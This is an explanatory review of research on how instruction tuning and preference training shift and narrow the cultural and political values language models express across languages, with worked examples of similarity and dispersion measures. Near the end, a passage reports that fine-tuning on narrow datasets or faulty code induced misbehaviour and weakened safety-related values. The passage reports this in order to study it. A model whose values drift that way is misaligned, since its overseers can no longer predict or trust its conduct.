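# How instruction tuning and preference training narrow the cultural values that language models express

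## How an assistant is made from a text predictor, and what "flattening" would mean

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and it writes by choosing one piece after another. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text in many languages. They then train it again to answer questions and carry out requests instead of just continuing the text. Some researchers argue that this later training also changes the values its answers express on matters such as abortion, religion or immigration, pulling them toward one narrow profile whatever language the user writes in. This profile is usually described as "American and liberal".

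Suppose somebody asks a model many times, in Swedish and in Arabic, whether abortion can ever be justified, yes or no. After only its initial training, the model answers yes 80% of the time in Swedish and 20% of the time in Arabic. The assistant that a company made from this model answers yes 90% of the time in both languages. The figures are invented and the choice of languages is arbitrary, but this is roughly what people mean when they complain of cultural flattening. The complaint covers three changes: the average answer moves, the answers become less varied, and the answers stop differing between languages. A model can undergo one of these changes without the others.

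### From text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model that has had only its initial training. Its data comes mostly from the open internet, and developers often don't disclose the details. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) could say little more than "internet" about the text behind Llama 2 and Mistral, two widely used base models. A base model treats a question as the start of a document and continues it with plausible text, which might be an answer or four more questions from the same questionnaire.

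The next step is supervised instruction tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. People write some of these examples, and other language models generate many of the rest. The examples are overwhelmingly in English. Ryan and colleagues ran language identification over the examples used to tune Tülu 2, an assistant built on Llama 2, and found that 86.9% were in English. The rest were in 50 other languages that the developers had not set out to include. UltraChat, the dataset used to tune the assistant Zephyr, was 99.9% English.

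The next step is preference training. Developers gather several answers to the same request, a judge ranks them, and training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the rankings to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant directly from the rankings, without a reward model. The judges may be people or another model. Meta used human judgements for Llama 2 Chat, while GPT-4 supplied the rankings for Tülu 2 and Zephyr. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that preference training can amplify a slight majority among the judges into a strong preference for the majority's view.

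Some developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The finished product is a chat model, and all the training that turns the base model into the chat model is called post-training.

Post-training is a plausible cause of flattening because developers control so much of it. They decide who writes the example answers, who ranks the model's answers, and which requests are included, whereas the initial training mostly uses whatever text is on the internet. To measure the effect of each stage, researchers need a copy of the model from each one, and companies do not always release them. Meta never published the SFT version of Llama 2 Chat, so outside researchers cannot separate the effects of its instruction tuning from those of its preference training. Copies from each stage are available for OLMo 3. *The Alignment Veto*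 (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, including OLMo 3 as a base model, after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning.

### What people answer

Testing whether a model's answers have moved toward American opinion requires data on how Americans and people elsewhere answer the same questions. Much of the research uses the World Values Survey (WVS). The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981 as an extension of a European survey, and according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) it has since covered more than 120 societies. The latest wave has over 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the questionnaire has more than 50 translations because it is translated into every language that at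 least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. This makes it unusually useful for testing a model in several languages. Many of the questions use scales. For example, respondents rate abortion from 1 to 10, with "never justifiable" at one end.

Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel explained these answers with two underlying dimensions, which form the axes of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A society is near the traditional end if its people tend to say that God is very important in their lives, that children should learn obedience and faith more than independence, and that abortion is never justifiable. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), a society is near the survival end if its people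 rank security above self-expression, describe themselves as not very happy, hesitate to trust others, would not sign a petition, and reject homosexuality.

The map rests on only ten indicators (*Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, 2026), so a researcher can place a model on it by asking ten questions, which is convenient but provides rather thin evidence. The map also depends on the analyst's choices. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) included only countries with complete data on all ten items, which left 88, while the map it aimed to replicate, by Tao and colleagues, had 107.

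Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) assembled a broader collection, GlobalOpinionQA, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS, and gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. The topics range from whether men make better business executives to whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Most of the questions were asked in only a few countries, so Ryan and colleagues had 245 left when they wanted to cover the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia equally.

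### Three changes under one name

Here again are the Swedish and Arabic answers from the beginning, with the three changes worked out.

| | Yes in Swedish | Yes in Arabic | Average | Spread within each language | Cross-language gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 60 points |
| Chat model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.3 | 0 points |

The average answer has shifted by 40 points. Most of this comes from Arabic, where yes gained 70 points against 10 in Swedish.

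The spread is the standard deviation of the answers, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. This equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of yes answers. For the base model it is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 in both Swedish and Arabic, and for the chat model it is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 in both languages. The spread has therefore fallen by a quarter, while the gap between the languages has closed completely.

The spread in the table is the spread within one language. Pooling the Swedish and Arabic answers would make the loss of variety look much larger, with the standard deviation falling from 0.5 to 0.3, because it would count the closing gap between the languages a second time. The pooled variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls by 0.16, of which 0.09 comes from the closing gap and only 0.07 from variety lost within each language.

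The average can change while the gap and the spread stay the same. Suppose the base model answers yes 60% of the time in Swedish and 20% in Arabic, and the chat model 80% and 40%. The average rises by 20 points, but the gap is still 40 points and the spread, averaged over the two languages, is unchanged.

Measuring a change in only the spread or only the gap requires a question with a scale, because on a yes/no question the share of yes answers determines the spread. On a ten-point scale, answers split evenly between 1 and 10 average 5.5, and so do answers split evenly between 5 and 6. If post-training replaces the first pattern with the second in every language, the spread shrinks by eight ninths, while the average and the gap between languages stay the same. The gap can also close without the spread changing. If Swedish answers cluster around 7 and Arabic ones around 3 before post-training,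 and both cluster around 5 afterward with as much scatter as before, the gap disappears and the overall average stays the same.

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) describe something close to a pure shift. They asked 15 instruction-tuned models to agree or disagree with 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The statements came from European voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Six of the models answered fairly consistently when the wording changed, and among these the language made very little difference. Weeber and colleagues then used DPO to train two models further, toward the left or toward the right, on English party manifestos only. Opinions moved almost equally in all five languages, so the average shifted while the gap between languages stayed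 near zero. The experiment cannot show whether an earlier stage of training had closed a wider gap, because all the models had already gone through instruction tuning.

Post-training can also increase variation. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares how favourably base and post-trained models treat different countries in their answers. In six of seven model families, the differences between countries widened with post-training. In Qwen, a Chinese family, the spread grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. This does not refute the claim that post-training flattens answers, because flattening concerns the range of answers to a single question, not differences in how a model treats countries. But it does show that whether post-training reduces variation depends on which kind of variation is measured.

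The gap between a model's answers in two languages is best judged against how much speakers of those languages differ, since they may simply agree. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) makes this comparison for the morals that people and models draw from the same stories in different languages. Nearly all the models produced morals that were more alike across languages than the human ones were. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in 12 of the 14 morals that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote across the languages. But the language of the question does sometimes affect chat models' answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), some models shifted toward traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi, while in French, Italian and Portuguese they mostly stayed in one corner of the cultural map.

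All of this concerns how a model answers when nobody tells it whose view to take. Dierking and colleagues use the term default collapse for a model that, in this situation, expresses one perspective and hardly any other. They distinguish this from a loss of steerability, where a model no longer adopts a different perspective even on request. Neither implies the other. A chat model might answer every unprompted question like a Californian and still answer accurately as a devout Jordanian when asked. Researchers often test steerability with country prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country.

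### How researchers measure it

Papers in this field seldom report the three changes separately. They usually give a single number for how similar a model's answers are to those of some population.

One such number uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call the model's answer shares P, the population's answer shares Q, and the average of the two M. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

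where the sums run over the answer options. The divergence is 0 if the model and the population answer identically and 1 if they have no answer in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity. Suppose that real Arabic speakers answer yes 20% of the time and real Swedish speakers 80%, just like the base model. The chat model, with its 90%, then has a similarity of 0.60 to the Arabic speakers and 0.99 to the Swedish ones.

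The similarity figures reported by Ryan and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues aren't directly comparable, although both papers draw on GlobalOpinionQA. Ryan and colleagues use one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while Durmus and colleagues use one minus the Jensen-Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. The Arabic similarity of 0.60 on the first measure becomes 0.37 on the second.

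The Jensen-Shannon measures also ignore the order of the options. Suppose everybody in a survey answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right, and one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as possible, yet both get a similarity of 0 because neither ever gives the answer that people gave. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used this case to argue for the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of answer shares into the other. Work here is the share moved times the number of steps it moves, so "a fair amount" is at distance 1 and "not at all" at distance 3. The paper divides the distance by its largest possible value, here 3, and subtracts the result from 1, which gives similarities of 0.67 and 0.

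These numbers can't be used to tell a shift from a loss of spread, since either can lower the similarity. Scores that use only averages are worse, because if half a country's people answer 1 and half answer 10, a model that always answers in the middle gets a perfect score. Zahraei and colleagues' main score compares a model's answer with a country's average, so they add Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein figures wherever the shape of the distribution matters to their argument.

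Dispersion retention measures only the spread of answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, divides the standard deviation of a model's simulated answers by the standard deviation of real people's answers to the same question in the same country. A value of 1 means the two spreads match, and 0 means every simulated person gives the same answer. In the running example, the chat model scores 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 in both languages. At a score of 0.5, the model keeps half of the standard deviation but only a quarter of the variance, so the same loss of spread looks larger when reported as variance.

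A score above 1 means that the simulated people disagree more than the real ones do. Ziaei found a score of 1.22 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. Some of that disagreement may be noise. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gave a range of models questions from an American census survey and found that their answers were much closer to an even split across the options than to the answers of any human population. If a base model's answers are partly random, then some of the spread that post-training removes did not reflect people's opinions in the first place.

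### Where the claim came from

Earlier work had asked particular models political questions and found answers typical of the left. In March 2023, Santurkar and colleagues studied this more systematically with survey data. They built OpinionQA from 15 Pew polls of Americans, with 1,498 questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups, and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on it. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option letter, rather than a written answer, to get a full distribution of responses. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while the OpenAI models with instruction tuning or human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people.

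The scores don't quite match the headline. Davinci, an OpenAI base model, had a similarity of 0.772 to very conservative Americans and 0.768 to very liberal ones. For text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, the figures were 0.661 and 0.711. The later model was less similar to both groups than the base model was, and least similar to very conservative Americans. This is because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no group of people is that unanimous. When Santurkar and colleagues shifted each group's answer distribution toward its most common answer, the model matched liberals and moderates well, so it was in effect giving a caricature of their views.

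Two of Santurkar and colleagues' findings do not fit the simple version of the claim well. AI21's feedback-trained model kept much the same profile as the base models, and text-davinci-003's answers on religion were closer to conservatives' views, although its other answers were liberal. The researchers also had to classify the models using what the companies had published, and they warn that at least one of the supposed base models may have had some instruction tuning.

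Their data covered only the United States, and they called for a global equivalent. Durmus and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, supplied one that June, called GlobalOpinionQA. They studied a single chat model, which Anthropic had trained with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a short list of written principles to guide training. Most of the people who gave feedback were North Americans. When asked the questions in English, the model gave answers closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. One question asked respondents to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 83.08% of Russians and 41.2% of Americans chose, so its answer to this question didn't match American opinion either.

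Durmus and colleagues tried two remedies. When they asked the model how someone from a named country would answer, its answers moved toward opinion in that country, but sometimes too far. For example, about 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, but the model chose that answer 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not help. The answers to the Russian questions remained closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinion in Russia.

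This work can't show that post-training Westernises a model, though people often cite it as evidence of that, because Durmus and colleagues had no base model in their comparison. They thought the mostly English training text and the mostly American feedback were both likely causes, and they did not try to separate them. In a footnote, they say they varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. That comparison with base models came in 2024, when Ryan and colleagues put the same kind of questions to base models, their SFT versions and their preference-trained versions.

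## What base models express in different languages, and how reliably it can be read

The base model in the Swedish and Arabic example answered just like the speakers of each language, but real base models may not. If a base model's Arabic answers never resembled those of Arabic speakers, post-training could not have removed that resemblance, and a chat model that answers similarly in every language may have lost very little.

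### Why a base model might mirror its languages, and why it might not

A base model learns to predict how a text continues, which depends on who is writing. Suppose most people who write about abortion in Swedish defend it, while most who write about it in Arabic condemn it. A model that predicts both well has to learn both tendencies, and nothing in its training forces it to reconcile them. On this view, a base model expresses different values in different languages because it predicts accurately.

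But even a perfect predictor of text would reflect the views of the people who write it, and they are not a nationally representative sample. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) point out that a small group of editors writes each Wikipedia, and that text from the wider web over-represents people with internet access. They also cite evidence that people express different views on Twitter than in surveys. A language usually isn't limited to one country, either. People from Morocco to Iraq write standard Arabic, and a model probably blends their views.

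The amount of text in a language also affects the values a model expresses in it. English dominates the training data, and a model stores what it learns from every language in the same network. Much of what it learns from English carries over to languages with little text, which improves its performance in them, but English speakers' opinions might carry over as well. Translations can also bring in foreign views. Arabic subtitles on an American film put American dialogue into Arabic, and a model trains on them as it would on any other Arabic text.

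### Early tests across languages

The first studies used models that fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. These models are much smaller than today's, but like base models they have had only their initial training. Arora and colleagues tested three of them, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, in 13 languages. They chose languages spoken mainly in one country or region, such as Romanian, Korean and Tagalog, so they could compare each with one country's survey results.

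The researchers rewrote survey questions as sentences with a blank. For example, a question about the importance of free time became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ...", which the model could complete with "important" or "unimportant". The score was the log probability of one word minus that of the other. They did this for 238 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from a survey of workplace values by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, and translated everything by machine.

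The models' answers differed between languages. On the WVS questions, between 42% and 51% of the 78 pairs of countries differed significantly, depending on the model, when chance would produce about 5%. But these differences were almost unrelated to the differences between people's answers in the survey. Arora and colleagues took 11 topics from the WVS, ranked the 13 countries on each topic by the model's answers and by the survey's, and correlated the two rankings. None of the 33 correlations across the three models was statistically significant. Averaged over the topics, they were 0.15 for mBERT, 0.06 for XLM and −0.01 for XLM-R. With only 13 countries, a moderate correlation on a single topic could easily fail to reach significance, but averages this close to zero make an undetected match unlikely.

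On ethical values, the topic that includes abortion, the models' rankings barely correlated with the survey (0.04, −0.02 and 0.03), but their correlations with one another were between 0.47 and 0.79. The models seem to have picked up something in common other than the opinions of each country's people. It might be the opinions of people who write online. It might also come from the method, because if the word for "unimportant" is rare in a language, that language gets a high score on every question that uses the word, whatever its speakers believe.

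In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) measured moral bias from models' internal representations rather than their answers. They compared XLM-R with five models, each trained on only one of English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I ...?" and found the axis along which the model's representations of these questions varied most. This axis runs from bad actions to good ones, so any other sentence can be given a moral score, usually between −1 and 1, based on its position along the axis.

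The scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.74 and 0.86 in all five languages, so the models had learned a fair amount about what people consider right and wrong. The researchers then checked whether English had made the other languages' scores more like its own in the shared model, XLM-R. If so, the scores for two languages should agree more in XLM-R than in the separate models.

| Agreement with English (correlation) | Separate models | Inside XLM-R |
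|---|---|---|
| German | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Czech | 0.92 | 0.90 |

German and Chinese moved toward English, while Arabic and Czech didn't. Arabic and Czech also had the least text in XLM-R's training data, with 5.4 and 4.4 gigabytes, and Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that the model had learned Czech badly. They found a much stronger effect in another version of XLM-R, trained on matching sentences in different languages. Its scores were so similar across languages that the cultural differences had nearly disappeared, even though the model hadn't been trained as an assistant.

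We can't learn much about contested values from any of these correlations. The test phrases were not designed to bring out cultural differences, and people everywhere agree about many of them. The researchers had also tuned all their own models on an English dataset or translations of it, which may already have made the models more alike across languages.

The researchers scored film subtitles in two languages and inspected the pairs with the largest gaps. Many of these gaps turned out to be mistakes. XLM-R gave the English phrase "Pure poison" a score of −0.69 but its German translation, "Pures Gift", a score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. The German for "I'll strangle you!" got 0.90, which is harder to explain. Anyone who saw only the scores might mistake such errors for differences in values between English and German speakers.

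Hämmerl and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire on moral priorities and compared the results with human answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. The models' scores varied between languages, but no model reproduced the human pattern. The human samples were a poor standard, since they came mostly from universities and leaned left. Still, the result agrees with that of Arora and colleagues. These early models expressed different values in different languages, but the differences mostly did not match those between the languages' speakers.

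### What newer base models distinguish internally

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven much larger base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers used moral foundations theory, in which moral judgement draws on the distinct concerns of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They asked whether base models already distinguish these concerns or whether post-training introduces the distinctions.

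For each moral concern, such as sanctity, they wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios and recorded the model's internal state after each one. They subtracted the average state for other scenarios from the average for the sanctity scenarios to get a "sanctity direction" inside the model. Then they fed in Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and measured how far the sanctity posts were from a baseline along this direction.

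All seven base models separated all five concerns, so the distinctions exist before post-training. The separation ranged from 0.16 standard deviations, which is slight, to 0.71.

Post-training changed the separation differently in each family. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. Yu and colleagues also shifted the models' internal states along each direction, and the models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed as expected in 68 of 70 cases. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to these shifts and Llama 3.1 8B more than three times as responsive.

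This is evidence that a base model has learned something about morality before a company trains it as an assistant. It also fits poorly with the idea that post-training does the same thing to every model. But a model can tell posts about sanctity from other posts without favouring sanctity, just as a liberal American can recognise a conservative argument about purity. A model that separates all five concerns could still answer every question as that liberal would. The experiments also used English text, so they cannot show whether a model gives sanctity more weight in Arabic than in English.

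### How a random answerer can pass for a balanced mirror

Researchers usually compare a base model with its chat version by giving both of them survey questions with lettered options. But a base model may not treat these as questions to answer. It might give most of its probability to a letter because of that letter's position in the list, or because A often follows the word "Answer".

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on 25 census questions. Every model favoured whichever option was labelled A, and many of the smaller ones chose it almost every time. To remove the effect of position, the researchers asked each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then almost evenly split on every question. They split evenly on sex, about as Americans do, but also on whether the respondent had given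 birth in the past year, to which very few Americans answer yes.

An even split after shuffling the answer options can hide a consistent preference for one position. A model that always picks A, regardless of the question, will choose "male" when that option comes first and "female" when the order is reversed, which averages to 50% each.

Such a model can appear to represent everyone fairly. Suppose again that 80% of Swedish speakers and 20% of Arabic speakers answer yes to the abortion question. The table compares a base model that matches both groups exactly, a base model that answers at random, and the chat model from the running example. Similarity is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

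| | Yes in Swedish | Yes in Arabic | Similarity to Swedish speakers | Similarity to Arabic speakers | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mirror | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random answerer | 50% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| Chat model | 90% | 90% | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The random answerer has a similarity of 0.93 to both groups, which would look like good, even-handed representation. Its answers are also more varied than people's. If post-training turned it into the chat model, its similarity to Arabic speakers would drop from 0.93 to 0.60, while its similarity to Swedish speakers would rise. A researcher could easily report that post-training had erased Arabic values, although the base model never expressed any. The chat model's Swedish slant would still be real, and Arabic speakers might reasonably object to it, but post-training would have added that slant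 rather than narrowed a richer set of values.

The cross-language gap distinguishes the two base models, since it is 60 points for the mirror and zero for the random answerer. But option order can produce a false gap. If yes always comes first, and the model is more biased toward the first option in Swedish than in Arabic, it will answer yes more often in Swedish without any difference in values. Researchers therefore need to shuffle the options in every language before measuring the gap.

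Random answers also create false similarities to particular groups. A random answerer has a similarity above 0.99 to any population that splits 55 to 45, so it seems to represent whichever group is most evenly split. According to *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, this partly explains why Santurkar and colleagues' base models came closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, whose answers were closer to an even split than those of other political, income or religious groups. The same relationship between evenness and similarity appeared across countries in the WVS and Pew questions that Durmus and colleagues used.

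The paper suggests that the liberal shift in OpenAI's later models might also be an artefact, but its census results only weakly support this. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question than base models' did, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. However, the census questions are about the respondent's life, and a language model has no income or health insurance. It could fail these questions and still give meaningful answers about abortion. The tests also stopped at Llama 3 and GPT-4, and newer models may handle multiple-choice questions better.

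A similar doubt applies to the political neutrality of base models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by David Rozado, who found that most chat models lean left on political tests while their base models are comparatively neutral. Random answers would look neutral as well. They average 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and they score near the centre on a test that adds up left-wing and right-wing answers.

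But randomness can't explain everything researchers have found in base models. Arora and colleagues found significant differences between half of all pairs of countries, and three models had similar rankings on ethical questions. Random answers would not produce either result. Base models have probably absorbed a good deal about values, and lettered options are a poor way to measure it.

### Why base models look more consistent

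Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found that base models answer consistently, which one might not expect if they answered at random. The researchers used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, including paraphrases and translations. The questions covered over 300 topics, some controversial, such as euthanasia, and others not, such as national parks. The researchers measured how much a model's answers differed between paraphrases of a question, between related questions on one topic, between translations, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

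The measure of inconsistency is a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the answers never change and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between two options. On related questions about American topics, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.12 as a base model and 0.19 as a chat model. Both were more consistent than the 84 people who took the same test, who averaged 0.29.

The chat model's scores varied much more by topic. It scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. People's scores also varied a lot by topic, so the chat model resembled them more in this respect. The other base models tested were also more consistent on paraphrases than their chat versions. For Llama 3, the paper's text and a chart caption give opposite accounts of which version did better.

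Base models could score as more consistent than chat models even if post-training doesn't make a model's values less steady. A model that gives 50% to each option on every question never changes its answers, so it gets a perfect consistency score of 0. A hesitant reversal also counts as much less inconsistent than a confident one. Suppose a base model answers yes 55% of the time to one wording and 45% to another, while a chat model goes from 95% to 5%. Both reverse their most likely answer, but the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.007 for the base model and 0.71 for the chat model. Moore and colleagues say they don't know why fine-tuned models are less consistent, and greater confidence may be part of the reason. Llama 3's base model didn't score exactly 0, so it wasn't splitting its answers perfectly evenly, but it could have been close.

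Consistency across languages is even harder to interpret. The large models did fairly well on this measure, which Moore and colleagues count in the models' favour because a bilingual person should give the same answer in both languages. But a base model that mirrored the speakers of each language should do badly wherever those speakers disagree. A random answerer would score perfectly on this measure too.

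### When the wording changes the answer

Chat models are more reliable than base models at choosing an option when told to, but their answers depend on how the researcher asks. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined studies that used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. Most of these studies forced the model to pick one of the listed answers, because chat models often avoid taking sides. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when nobody forced them, and that the answers also changed with the method of forcing and the wording of the question. Open-ended questions, which are closer to what users ask, produced different answers again.

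Moore and colleagues argue that such instability is mostly a problem of smaller models, since the models they tested with at least 34 billion parameters gave largely consistent answers to paraphrased questions. But large models can be unstable in other ways. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison.

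Comparing the effect of reversing the answer scale with the differences between countries makes the effect look worse than it is. Country averages lie close together because averaging hides the disagreement within each country, whereas a model that gives one answer to a four-point question can only change its answer by 0.33 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, if reversing the scale has a larger effect than the typical difference between countries, a single run of a questionnaire can't show which country a model resembles. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) had already found large order effects in two Llama 2 models, and the effect was larger in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one.

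The choice of answer options can matter just as much. An earlier study asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries on a four-point scale with no middle option, and also found a ranking. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries, and the ranking disappeared. The same chat model could therefore appear to have lost all variety or to have strong preferences, depending on whether researchers offer a middle option. It isn't obvious which result better describes its values. The neutral answer may be closer to what a user would see, but the forced one might reveal a leaning that affects the model's answers elsewhere.

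Khan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a more practical task, where models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating changed the results considerably. The ratings for long-term against short-term orientation differed by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

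Many studies avoid refusals and hedging by reading the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did. This makes base and chat models easier to compare, but the probabilities may not reflect the answers users see. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that these probabilities do not reliably match the answers instruction-tuned models write.

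Before-and-after comparisons are also harder to interpret because the two models usually get different prompts. Ziaei gave the chat models a three-turn conversation and the base model the same content as plain text to continue, since a base model has no chat format. Ziaei's dispersion retention score of 1.22 for the base version of Llama 3.1 therefore comes from a different prompt than the later versions' scores. If option order or response format can move a chat model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, switching from plain text to conversation could plausibly do the same. Giving the chat model the plain-text prompt as well would show how much of the change comes from the prompt and how much from the training.

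## How instruction tuning sets a model's values

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't show which stage of training changed the answers. Supervised instruction tuning, which comes before preference training, can change a model's opinions a great deal, even when developers chose the examples for reasons unrelated to politics or morality.

### How a few thousand examples can change an opinion

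SFT goes through each example answer word by word (strictly, in pieces of words) and checks how much probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th word of the answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for the next batch of examples.

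Suppose the request in a training example is "Should the country admit more immigrants?" and the example answer starts with "There are good arguments on both sides". The base model starts its reply with "Yes" 30% of the time, "No" 30% and "There" 10%. The first word of the example answer adds −ln 0.1 = 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability of "There" to 90%, the word adds only 0.1. But "Yes" and "No" now have a combined probability of at most 10%, although no example showed that either was wrong.

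The loss is lowest when the model gives each kind of answer as often as it appears in the examples. If 70% of the example answers on a topic avoid taking sides, about 70% of the model's answers to similar requests should do the same. SFT can therefore narrow a model's answers without exaggerating the proportions in the examples, as long as the examples are less varied than the base model's training text.

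It is less obvious why SFT should affect opinions on topics that the examples barely mention. A base model can write like many different kinds of people, and SFT probably trains it to write like a polite, helpful person whatever the topic, because that single change makes several thousand polite, helpful answers more likely at once. The model may then also express the opinions that such people tend to express in its original training text. If they mostly favour immigration, the model might too, even if none of the SFT examples are about immigration.

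*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a report from the AI safety research programme MATS, provides some evidence for this. Its experiments included training a Llama model separately on three datasets, one each about finance, medicine and sport, all known to induce misbehaviour. Although the topics had little in common, the resulting models ranked values similarly. Training OLMo on faulty code also weakened some values related to safety. These are extreme cases, but they show that training on a narrow subject can change a model's answers on other subjects.

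### Where the answers come from

People write some SFT answers from scratch. For the Aya Dataset, for example, a large international group wrote prompts and responses in their own languages. Writing examples by hand is slow and expensive, so developers also use logs of conversations with existing chatbots, or have a chatbot generate the examples.

Language models wrote much of the text in these datasets. WildChat, a popular dataset of chat logs, has real users' requests, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, which are what SFT teaches a model to reproduce. Alpaca is almost entirely synthetic. Its developers started with 175 requests and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce about 52,000 more. Training on Alpaca therefore teaches a model to answer like text-davinci-003, which Santurkar and colleagues had found to give a caricature of liberal and moderate American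 opinion.

A model can pick up another model's preferences from training examples that never state them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested this through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on a "teacher" model's answers. The researchers trained the students on teachers' answers to 5,000 questions from each of several task datasets. Neither the questions nor the answers contained explicit opinions about demographic groups, yet the students picked up their teachers' preferences about such groups in every combination of teacher, dataset, demographic attribute and student tested.

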